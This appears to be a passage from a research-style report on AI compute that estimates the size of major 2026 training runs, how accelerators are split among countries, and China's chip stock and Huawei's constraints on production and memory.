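| Short test | Meta | Published 2026 | 98,000 H100s | Developer |
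| LongCat-2.0 | Meituan | 2026 | About 50,000 Chinese chips | Press and analysts |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 2026 | More than 100,000 Blackwells | Developer |

Astra was OpenAI's largest training run so far and took place at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If the chips were GB200s, 100,000 of them would equal about 253,000 H100e and fill two of the eight buildings at Abilene.

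Grok 4 may have used more chips than Astra but less computing power. Musk's count of 230,000 GPUs was for Grok in general, not specifically for Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the most it had recorded for any run before Astra. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, 200,000 H100s would need about 73 days to perform that many operations, and 100,000 GB200s would need about 58. Astra was probably the larger run if it lasted more than two months, but OpenAI does not appear to have published how long it took.

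Some large companies use far fewer chips. Microsoft trained its own MAI-Base-1 on 8,192 GB200s at one site, according to Lockwood, who writes about supercomputers. That is about 21,000 H100e.

### Chinese runs

Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, released LongCat-2.0 in June 2026 and said it had trained the model entirely on domestic chips. It is unclear whether Meituan itself ever gave the figure of 50,000 chips. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, treats it as a company disclosure, while XYZ Labs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* traces it to Chinese media reports. The model card, Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, gives only "millions of accelerator-days". If the total were two million, 50,000 chips would have taken 40 days.

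The type of chip is also uncertain. Meituan said its accelerators had less memory than the 80 gigabytes of an Nvidia H800, so Cunningham suggests they were Huawei's older Ascend 910B, which has 64 gigabytes. Others suggest the 910C, which combines two processors with 64 gigabytes each. Fifty thousand 910Cs would equal about 40,000 H100e, and the same number of 910Bs roughly half that. Astra's cluster had at least six times as much computing power as a cluster of 50,000 910Cs would have, and about 13 times as much as one of 50,000 910Bs.

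The gap in total computation between LongCat-2.0 and the largest American runs is even wider. LongCat-2.0 has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion of them for each token, so training it on 35 trillion tokens took about 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations, a fiftieth of the estimate for Grok 4. Cunningham calculates that this would take 50,000 910Bs about 33 days, assuming the 30% utilisation that Huawei reported for a run on about 6,000 Ascends. This makes the claim plausible, so Chinese chips can probably handle a run of this size.

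DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in July 2026 that the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei accelerators. Cunningham concludes that DeepSeek could use these to run its models for users and to do much of the later stages of training. There is no good evidence that DeepSeek used them for its V4 model's pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from trillions of tokens. DeepSeek and Moonshot, another leading Chinese developer, still seem to keep their Nvidia chips for their most important training runs.

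### What limits the number of chips

In a large run, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes different data. After every step, which takes perhaps 20 seconds, the groups combine the changes they have calculated, called gradients, so that the copies stay identical. One slow chip or link can leave all the others waiting.

Communication takes longer when GPUs are farther apart. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta connected 98,000 H100s in four buildings. A message to another rack nearby took 7 times as long as one inside a single rack, and a message to another building took 30 times as long. Meta therefore divided the GPUs into 12 groups of 8,192, kept each group inside one building and sent only the gradients between buildings. Each GPU reached about 450 trillion operations a second, a little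 under half of an H100's 16-bit peak. OpenAI says the network protocol it developed for its largest GB200 clusters spreads each transfer over hundreds of paths and routes around a broken link within microseconds.

Failures are harder to avoid, because larger groups of chips break down more often and take longer to restart. Meta's jobs on about 32,000 GPUs lost only 3–5% of their time. At 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes. If every GPU has to stop and restart each time, which takes up to 10 minutes, as few as 8 of those 18 minutes (44%) are productive.

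That may be too pessimistic. The smaller job had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. At that rate, a job on 100,000 GPUs, which need about 12,500 servers, would be interrupted about every 50 minutes. If each restart took 10 minutes, 80% of the time would be left for training.

Meta's solution was to restart only the group with the broken chip while the other 11 kept running. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that this shortens the complete stop to three minutes and raises productive time from 44% to 80%. They assume that two software fixes work as intended. Using the delays Meta measured, which came to nearly five minutes, I get about 72%.

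The third limit is the batch, the amount of data that the cluster processes in one step. Llama 3's batch was 16 million tokens, or about 1,000 for each of its 16,000 GPUs, and each step took about six seconds. With 100,000 GPUs and the same batch, each GPU would get only 160 tokens and finish in about a second, but exchanging the gradients would take as long as before. A developer can make the batch larger to keep the chips busy, but the model then gets fewer updates from the same data, and beyond a certain size a larger batch hardly improves each update.

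### Training across several sites

Developers have trained single models across more than one data centre. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) names GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples, though the distances between the data centres are not public.

Microsoft has built a dedicated fibre network to connect its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, and later others. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a company manager calls this "a network of sites supporting that one job". Microsoft spread the work over distant sites because no single place had enough land and power.

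Light in a fibre takes about five milliseconds to cover the roughly 1,000 kilometres between the two sites, a delay that hardly matters in a 20-second step. The amount of data is a bigger problem. At two bytes each, the gradients of a trillion-parameter model total two terabytes, and sending them once within 20 seconds requires a bandwidth of 800 gigabits a second.

Microsoft has not named a model that it trained across both sites. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes training as a range of workloads, which the company can assign to whichever site has free chips, so two linked sites may be working on separate jobs.

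Sites with slower connections can exchange results less often, but this can make the model worse. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes training a small model across three supercomputers. Communication overhead was only 6% when the sites exchanged results every 1,000 steps. After 20,000 steps, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 34.7, compared with 28.2 for a model trained in one place.

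### What developers no longer disclose

Outsiders can reconstruct the Llama 3 run because Meta published the model's size, the amount of data, the number of GPUs and the utilisation. For Astra, OpenAI gave only the site and a minimum number of GPUs. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman declined to discuss the model's size or architecture. *What Is Grok 5?* (Anna, 2026) reports that SpaceX has named Colossus 2 as the site for training Grok 5, but outsiders can't tell from the site's name how many of its chips the run uses.

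The figures companies do give can be ambiguous. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that when Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote "100K+" about Astra, he could have meant GPUs or racks of 72. He almost certainly meant GPUs, since 100,000 racks would hold 7.2 million. Huang added that 400,000 GPUs would come online next. The eight buildings at Abilene have room for about that many in total, so he may have meant the completed site, but he did not say whether OpenAI would use them for a single run.

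## How is the world's stock of accelerators divided among countries?

About 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, which leaves 18% for the rest of the world. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* bases these shares on customs records and domestic chip production figures. China's share is about half as large if chips are counted by their owners' nationality instead of by location.

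### The world total

By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e, three times as much as a year earlier, and about 16 million of that was running. Growth has since slowed slightly. The total sold rose 2.6-fold between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, according to a Russian report on Epoch AI's estimates, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The total was about 12 million H100e in mid-2025, so it was about 31 million in mid-2026, half of it from Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

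Quarterly sales point to the same total. Chip makers sold about 4 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, and Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the first half of 2026 would have added about 11 million to the 20 million sold by the end of 2025. About 25 million H100e were running in mid-2026 if chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, or 20 million if they take two. If sales keep growing at the same rate, the total sold will be close to 50 million by the end of 2026.

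Some sources still cite an older figure of 15 million, which comes from the first version of Epoch AI's sales data. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) dates that version to 8 January. The figure is close to the 16 million Epoch AI now gives for the third quarter of 2025, so the first version probably did not include the fourth quarter. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the data covered Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It left out smaller makers such as China's Cambricon.

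### Owner and location

Oracle's data centre on the Indonesian island of Batam had about 84,000 H100e in the spring of 2026. Those chips count as American by owner but Indonesian by location. American companies have many data centres abroad. In Malaysia, according to iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026), Amazon and Oracle have each invested $6 billion, Microsoft and Google have each invested $2 billion, and Google's parent company announced another $15 billion in November. Those sums cover data centres in general, so they don't show how many accelerators are there.

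Some sites involve more than one country. At Sines, in Portugal, the British company Nscale owns chips that Microsoft, an American company, uses. Stargate UAE, a campus under construction in Abu Dhabi, belongs to the Emirati company G42, so it will count as Emirati by owner and location, but its user is the American company OpenAI. G42 is also one of the users of a data centre in New York State.

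The distinction matters to governments because they have different powers over a company headquartered in their country and over a building on their soil. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, found similar gaps throughout the AI industry. For example, Swiss companies are linked to nine positions in the supply chain, while activity in Switzerland accounts for only one. Liu and Turobov add that neither link is enough to show that a government has control.

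The table compares the two counts for the United States and China.

| Count | Up to | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| By owner | End of 2025 | At least 74% | Just over 5% |
| By location | End of 2025 | 68–69% | – |
| By location | June 2026 | 72% | Just under 10% |

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The chips at xAI's two Memphis sites add nearly three percentage points. The full American-owned share is higher, because CoreWeave and many smaller American owners also have chips, but there is no full breakdown of owners by nationality.

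The location figure for the end of 2025 is calculated from the share of the world's new computing power that the United States received in each period. That share was 60–63% each year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that reproduces Epoch AI's results. Weighting each share by the amount sold in that period gives a US share of 68–69% of the total at the end of 2025. The same calculation gives 72% for June 2026, which matches Epoch AI's own total.

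American companies therefore owned at least 74% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025, while 68–69% was located in the United States. If both estimates are right, these companies had at least a million H100e abroad, but the gap is small enough to be an error in either estimate. The owner count is based on chip sales, so it may also include some chips that were still in foreign server factories on their way to the United States.

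Counted by owner, China had about a million H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* notes that this is less than any one of the top American hyperscalers owns. Counted by location, China had about three million in June 2026. The difference is partly six months of growth and probably partly smuggling, because the owner count leaves out smuggled chips. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e would raise China's share by owner to about 8.5%. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 2.8 million H100e, but that includes machines Chinese companies rent abroad.

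China has a larger share of the world's accelerators than of the world's computing power. It received about 18% of the accelerators by number, so the average one in China has about half the computing power of the average one elsewhere.

### The 2025 study of AI supercomputers

Before these estimates existed, national shares usually came from a list of individual machines. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues compiled data on 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025 for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The United States had about 75% of the machines' total performance and China 15%. Epoch AI published the same shares for May 2025 and noted that Germany, Japan and France, traditional leaders in scientific supercomputing, had become marginal. The main reason was that large technology companies, most of them American, now owned most of the computing power.

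These shares come from a dataset that covered only 10–20% of the world's total performance, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI*, and the missing machines could easily have been distributed differently among countries. Chinese systems are especially hard to verify. The Federal Reserve (2026), using the same kind of data up to July 2025, treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds and left China out of its chart of planned clusters because so little information was available.

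The newer estimates, based on chip sales and trade, put the American share at about the same level, 72%, but China's at 10% instead of 15%. China's share should have risen if the old sample had mainly missed Chinese machines, so the sample may have missed even more American ones. China's share has probably also fallen since early 2025, as the United States has taken more of the new chips.

### Chips running and chips announced in other countries

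Outside the United States and China, most of the large figures are for chips that have only been announced. On 1 July 2026, Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) listed 100,128 Nvidia GB200s and GB300s as deployed (5% of the total), 308,640 as installing and 1.66 million as announced.

The table uses Air Street Press' chip counts, with three exceptions. The figures for Stargate UAE are Epoch AI's projections from June, the British count is the published size of the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, and the European Commission gave the size of its gigafactories in 2025. The table counts each GH200, which contains one Hopper GPU, as one H100e.

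| Country | Named systems running | H100e running | Announced | H100e announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | None listed | – | Stargate UAE | 250,000 (due December 2026), 2 million (2028) |
| Saudi Arabia | None listed | – | HUMAIN: up to 600,000 GB300s | 1.5 million |
| South Korea | Naver Cloud, SK Telecom: about 5,000 Blackwells | 11,000 | National programme: 260,000 Blackwells | 590,000–660,000 |
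| Germany | JUPITER: 23,536 GH200s; Deutsche Telekom: 10,000 Blackwells | 46,000 | None listed | – |
| France | Mistral's Bruno: 13,800 GB300s | 35,000 | None listed | – |
| Britain | Isambard-AI: 5,448 GH200s | 5,000 | None listed | – |
| Japan | SoftBank: 4,000 Blackwells | 9,000 | None listed | – |
| India | E2E Networks: 1,024 Blackwells | 2,000 | None listed | – |
| European Union | See Germany and France | – | Gigafactories: about 100,000 chips each | About 250,000 each, with GB300s |

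Stargate UAE had no chips running when Epoch AI last observed it, in November 2025. Its first stage was due at the start of December 2026, but Epoch AI estimated that date six months in advance, and many American sites on the same list have opened late. The figure of "up to" 600,000 for HUMAIN, a Saudi state-backed AI company, is a maximum that it may never reach.

A British total could be misleading if it counted chips by owner. Nscale, a British company, has committed 200,000 GB300s to Microsoft, equal to about 505,000 H100e and nearly 100 times the size of Isambard-AI. Counting them would make Britain one of the larger holders of AI computing power, but most of the chips would be in other countries, including Portugal and the United States.

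The index's figures for running systems are far too low to be national totals. Its deployed chips in all countries, including the US, add up to fewer than 800,000 H100e, or about 2.5% of what chip makers had sold worldwide by mid-2026. Air Street Press notes that national supercomputers are easy to count because their owners publish exact figures, while private fleets are larger and harder to observe. In July, the index also listed 110,000 GPUs at Colossus 2 as still being installed, though Epoch AI counts that first batch as running since the previous October.

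By the customs-based shares, 18% of the world's computing power is outside the United States and China, which would be about 5.6 million H100e in mid-2026. The named systems in Germany, France, Britain, South Korea, Japan and India total about 109,000, or 2% of that. Most of the rest is probably in commercial data centres, including those of American cloud companies and those in Southeast Asia that Chinese companies rent. A single campus in Malaysia, run by the data-centre company DayOne, had about 280,000 H100e in January 2026.

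Some published rankings of countries appear to mix planned chips with existing ones. Voronoi, a data graphics site, gives the United States 39.6 million H100e and the United Arab Emirates 23 million. The American figure alone is more than all the chips sold worldwide by mid-2026. The Emirati total supposedly comes from about 188,000 chips, which would make each chip worth 122 H100e, but a GB300 is worth only 2.53. The most likely explanation is that the ranking includes the full computing power of planned campuses that have not yet disclosed how many chips they will hold.

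### A national programme and one American site

South Korea's programme of 260,000 Blackwells is one of the largest any government has announced. When complete, it would have less computing power than Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio and 40–45% as much as Colossus 2 has today. The United States took in about 8.6 million H100e in the first half of 2026, so the whole Korean programme equals about two weeks of American supply.

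The systems already running are much smaller. Germany's JUPITER has 1.6% of the computing power of Colossus 2. One of the eight buildings at OpenAI's Abilene site has about 127,000 H100e, more than all the named systems in Germany, France, Britain, South Korea, Japan and India combined. A European gigafactory with 100,000 GB300s would have about as much computing power as two Abilene buildings, and nearly six such gigafactories would be needed to match Colossus 2.

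Only the two Gulf projects are on the scale of the largest American sites. HUMAIN's 600,000 GB300s would have slightly more computing power than Colossus 2 has today, and the first stage of Stargate UAE would have 17% as much as Colossus 2. In 2028 Stargate UAE could have 2 million H100e, about half of what Epoch AI projects for Meta's Hyperion. When complete, the Emirati, Saudi and South Korean projects would together have about 4.1 million H100e, the same as Hyperion alone.

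## How many accelerators do Chinese companies have in China?

At the start of 2026, Chinese companies had about 4.4 million legally acquired accelerators in China, totaling about 1.4 million H100e. That is slightly less computing power than Colossus 2 has today. Chinese-designed chips provided two-thirds of the 1.4 million H100e. The table uses counts ChinaTalk published in April 2026. It excludes smuggled and rented capacity, which makes up the rest of ChinaTalk's 2.8 million H100e total.

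| Chips | Designer | Number | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Nvidia | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | Nvidia | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | Nvidia | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | Nvidia | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| MI250X, MI308X | AMD | 36,000 | 22,000 |
| Ascend 910B | Huawei | 600,000 | 202,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 650,000 | 499,000 |
| T-Head chips | Alibaba | 470,000 | 71,000 |
| Kunlunxin chips | Baidu | 200,000 | 26,000 |
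| Cambricon chips | Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 |
| Hygon chips | Hygon | 160,000 | 27,000 |
| Others | Enflame, Iluvatar, Moore Threads, MetaX, Biren | 195,000 | 37,000 |
| Total | | 4.4 million | 1.37 million |

The imported chips come to about 463,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 395,000 to 570,000. The Chinese-designed chips come to 904,000, with an interval of 560,000 to 1.1 million. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the total is probably between 1.0 and 1.6 million H100e. The count includes any chips that have worn out, and some of the A100s are now six years old.

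Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned about a million H100e at the end of 2025, counting only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips. ChinaTalk's figures for those three come to 1.16 million. The two estimates aren't independent, because ChinaTalk took its Nvidia and Huawei numbers from Epoch AI.

### What Nvidia sold between the controls

Chinese companies could buy A100s freely until the American controls of October 2022. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for China. They had about the same arithmetic speed as the A100 and H100 but slower links to other chips, which kept them within the rules for a year. H800s are 6% of the legally imported chips but provide a quarter of the total computing power of those imports. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

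After the United States banned both chips in October 2023, Nvidia replaced them with the much slower H20. Most of the roughly one million Nvidia GPUs that reached China legally in 2024 were probably H20s, based on *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). The United States began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025. According to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, Nvidia sold no H20s in China in its next full quarter.

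China's 1.5 million H20s count as 224,000 H100e in the table, but they are worth far more than that for inference. According to ChinaTalk, an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at serving users because of its high memory bandwidth.

### How many chips does Huawei make?

By early 2026, Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025. SemiAnalysis puts the 2025 figure at 805,000, including 653,000 910Cs, up from 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024.

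Other estimates were much lower. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department expected all of China to make 200,000 AI chips that year, while people familiar with Huawei's plans said 300,000 to 400,000. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025), McGuire used 800,000 only as a deliberately aggressive assumption. If Huawei made only 200,000 910Cs, the estimated stock of Chinese-designed chips would fall to about 560,000 H100e, the bottom of ChinaTalk's range.

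The higher estimates are more plausible because Huawei had the parts. In 2023 and 2024, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors, produced nearly three million dies (the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic) for Huawei's Ascend chips, which Huawei ordered through a front company to get around the export controls. Each Ascend 910C chip uses two dies, so three million is enough for up to 1.5 million chips.

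Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, equal to about 880,000 H100e. Huawei expected to ship the same number of chips, according to the Wall Street Journal. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips, equal to 23 million H100e. Nvidia would therefore make about four times as many chips as Huawei, and each would be almost seven times as fast on average. Measured in H100e, Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's.

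Adding 880,000 H100e to the earlier stock gives about 2.2 million by the end of 2026, excluding other Chinese makers' production that year. Some of Huawei's chips from the last few months will not be running by then.

### Why memory is the limit

Most accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor. The United States restricted HBM exports to China in December 2024. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only beginning to produce it in volume.

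Epoch AI builds its 2026 estimate by working out how many Ascends each source of memory could support:

| Chip | Source of memory | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Old stock of foreign HBM, plus HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

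Both versions of the 950 are worth about 0.51 H100e, and a 910C is worth about 0.76:

1,070,000 × 0.51 + 430,000 × 0.76 ≈ 870,000 H100e

The 430,000 depends on how much foreign memory Huawei had left. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of HBM before the controls took effect, and Epoch AI assumes that 80% of them, 10.4 million, went to Huawei. A 910B uses four stacks and a 910C uses eight, and about a fifth of the chips fail during assembly. Huawei would have used about 7.6 million stacks by the end of 2025, leaving 2.8 million:

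2.8 million ÷ 8 × 80% = 280,000 chips

Smuggled memory accounts for the other 150,000, because Huawei could use it in 2025 and save some of its own stock for 2026. Epoch AI infers the amount of smuggling from unusually high revenue at two memory distributors and calls its estimate highly speculative. Even without any smuggled memory, Huawei's 2026 output would be about 725,000 H100e, or 3% of Nvidia's.

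Half of the 2026 chips do not use HBM. The 950PR reads 1.6 terabytes a second from its memory, compared with 4 for the 950DT. The 950PR is therefore better suited to reading a user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, than to writing the reply, which takes a lot of memory bandwidth.

Manufacturing the processors is also slow. SMIC, the Chinese company that now makes most of Huawei's chips, needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend, according to JP Morgan estimates reproduced by SoylentNews. TSMC needs about three months for similar technology. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, says the company lacks the capacity to meet demand even in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

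### Huawei's output to 2028

Epoch AI expects the old stock of foreign HBM to run out in 2026. If Huawei then used only Chinese HBM, its output would grow to about a million H100e in 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's. CXMT is set to increase its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. But Chinese HBM is enough for only about 120,000 H100e of Ascends in 2026, so the growth by 2028 would roughly replace the output Huawei now gets using other kinds of memory.

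Slow processors become a larger problem for Huawei as the memory shortage eases. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can provide to Huawei, and its chips do 2.7 times as much arithmetic per gigabyte. By 2028 the memory gap should shrink to 11 times, but the gap in arithmetic per gigabyte should grow to about nine times. Multiplying the two gives a total gap in computing power of about 200 times in 2026 and 100 times in 2028.

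The next table converts the speeds in Tom's Hardware's September 2026 list of planned chips into H100e.

| Chip | Planned date | H100e per chip | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 0.51 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 0.51 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia R200 (Rubin) | Late 2026 | 8.8 | 19.2 |
| Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | 1.0 | 9.6 |
| Ascend 960PR | Third quarter of 2027 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
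| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 1.8 | 14.4 |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 3.6 | 38.4 |

The 950 does less arithmetic than the older 910C. Huawei made the 950's dies about 40% smaller, probably because too many of the large dies SMIC makes are defective. The 970 should come close to Nvidia's B200 four years after the B200 appeared.

Huawei will probably make more than a million H100e in 2028, because the 1% projection leaves out chips with slower memory. The 960PR has a quarter of the 960DT's memory bandwidth, which suggests that Huawei will keep making slower-memory chips. Another 750,000 chips a year at the 960PR's speed would add about 760,000 H100e, but Huawei's output would still be less than 2% of Nvidia's.

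Even large-scale smuggling of HBM would not let Huawei catch up with Nvidia. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it got from Chinese suppliers in 2028, for more than $40 billion, it could produce about 11 million H100e, or 11% of Nvidia's output. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030.

### Cambricon and the other makers

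The other Chinese designers together sold about 1.2 million chips, nearly as many as Huawei, but these total only 204,000 H100e. That is 0.17 H100e per chip, about the same as an H20. Cambricon's chips are faster than most, at 0.26 H100e each. Cunningham estimates that Cambricon shipped 142,000 accelerators in 2025, which would be most of the 170,000 in ChinaTalk's count.

ChinaTalk's figures for some of the smaller companies stop in mid-2025, so the total is probably a little low. Growth will be difficult because Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba compete with Huawei for CXMT's memory.

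A buyer cannot easily combine different makes of accelerator in one training run, because they use different software and exchange data differently. Cunningham notes that the other makes can still do separate work, such as experiments and inference, which leaves more Ascends free for the main run.

### What individual companies hold

Epoch AI has not broken down its total for China by company. The most specific figures are for DeepSeek and come from a leaked transcript of a conversation between its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine.

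OKDiario's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU* reports that Liang says in the transcript that DeepSeek has the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-generation chips, and that Huawei has allotted it 16,000 chips. If the Huawei chips are 950s, they come to about 8,000 H100e. The 20,000 may already include them, but even if it doesn't, DeepSeek would have under 30,000 H100e, less than a fiftieth of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

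Liang also says that training a model that uses 800 billion parameters at a time would need 200,000 Huawei Ascend chips, or 50,000 GB300s. This is an example of an enormous training run, not an order. The GB300s would have about 25% more computing power, measured by peak 8-bit speed.

TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia, and to use them for inference. They would provide about 81,000 H100e, roughly three to four times what the transcript suggests DeepSeek has now. But 160,000 is half the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so delivery could take a long time. DeepSeek also wants to train on Chinese chips. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reported that Liang expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the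 fourth quarter of 2026.

Most of the evidence on ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent concerns orders and plans. All three ordered large numbers of Nvidia chips, and ByteDance and Tencent said they would use Huawei's chips for inference and keep Nvidia's for training. If the three had bought every H20 in China and divided them equally, each would have about 500,000 chips, or only 75,000 H100e. Alibaba also has its own T-Head chips, though it may not have kept all 470,000 of them. Baidu likewise has its own Kunlunxin chips and may not have kept them all.

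### Horinger and other large sites

Huawei owns a large number of accelerators as well as making them. Its campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI sites in China that outsiders have studied in detail. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the campus has 81,000 H100e and 170 megawatts of IT power. The chips are about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*.

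| Date | Building that opens | Total IT power (MW) | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Building 1 | 42 | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | Building 4 | 87 | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | Building 5 | 170 | 81,000 |
| December 2026 (projected) | Building 2 | 216 | 104,000 |
| February 2028 (projected) | Building 6 | 351 | 141,000 |

Epoch AI treats a building as running when it looks finished and satellite images show coloured streaks on the cooling fans, a sign that the blades are turning. It estimates from the cooling equipment that the first four buildings to open could support 286 megawatts. The site's substation can supply 304 megawatts and its backup generators 230, so the estimate is reasonable.

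The IT power in the table is lower than 286 megawatts because Epoch AI assumes that only 76% of the racks are in use, which gives about 217 megawatts. That percentage is for the whole Horinger district. If Huawei's own racks were full, the three buildings running now would have about 107,000 H100e.

Horinger provides about 480 H100e per megawatt, compared with 1,184 at Colossus 2. With Colossus 2's chips, the same 170 megawatts would provide about 200,000 H100e. The gap comes mostly from the performance of each chip rather than the number of chips. Each Ascend at Horinger needs about 1,500 watts of IT power, nearly three-quarters as much as a GB200, but a 910C does only 30% as much arithmetic as a GB200.

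Epoch AI expects Building 6 to use the 950DT, which would give it even less computing power per megawatt. It would add about 37,000 H100e for 135 megawatts, or about 270 per megawatt. That ratio greatly understates the 950DT's efficiency at inference. Cunningham estimates that the chip uses a third as much energy as a 910C for each piece of text it produces, which is about as much as Nvidia's GB300 uses.

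Horinger had 7% of Colossus 2's computing power when Epoch AI published its study of the site in early November. Colossus 2 has since grown, and Horinger now has 5.5% as much computing power. Huawei's Wuhu campus has less than Horinger today, but Xataka reports that Wuhu is due to reach about 151,000 H100e in December 2027.

Antena 3's *China vrea să construiască cel mai mare centru de date din lume*, which draws on CNN's reporting, names the shortage of advanced chips as the main obstacle for these sites, so the number of buildings in China is a poor guide to the number of accelerators. Electricity and land are not holding the sites back. China plans almost 90 data centres in Ulanqab, another city in Inner Mongolia, where builders put up most of one large industrial park in two years.

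### Official Chinese totals

The Chinese government publishes national totals in exaflops, or billions of billions of operations a second. One of ChinaTalk's readers pointed to a speech on the National Data Administration's website that gives 1,590 exaflops of AI computing at the end of 2025. The reader's summary does not mention the precision of the numbers, and the conversion depends on it:

| If the total is for | Speed of one H100 (TFLOP/s) | 1,590 exaflops would equal |
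|---|---|---|
| 8-bit numbers | 1,979 | 800,000 H100s |
| 16-bit numbers | 989 | 1.6 million H100s |
| 32-bit numbers | 67 | 24 million H100s |

The 32-bit reading is impossible because it implies more AI chips than had been sold worldwide by then. The 16-bit reading is fairly close to ChinaTalk's estimate, but that is weak support because the 8-bit reading is also plausible, and the official total may include older or less specialised chips that analysts leave out.

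*More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) gives an official national target of 300 exaflops for 2025, measured at 32 bits. The target covers China's total computing capacity, including scientific supercomputers and ordinary data centres as well as AI centres. The 1,590 exaflops figure uses a different precision and covers different machines, so it doesn't show that China beat the target fivefold. Neither figure can be compared with totals in H100e without more information.

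### Can larger systems make up for slower chips?

Huawei's strategy is to link many more chips than Nvidia does. Liao, in *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang’s Judgment*, argues that analysts should therefore compare whole systems instead of single chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910Cs with optical cables, while Nvidia's GB200 rack has 72 GPUs. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, the Huawei system has 1.7 times the arithmetic speed of the Nvidia rack, 3.6 times the memory and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth, but uses 3.9 times as much power.

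A large linked system is particularly useful for models made up of many "experts", only a few of which process each piece of text. Spreading the experts over hundreds of chips leaves each chip with less to store and calculate. Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes* says that Huawei's software can put a single expert on each processor die, and that this is difficult even with Nvidia's software.

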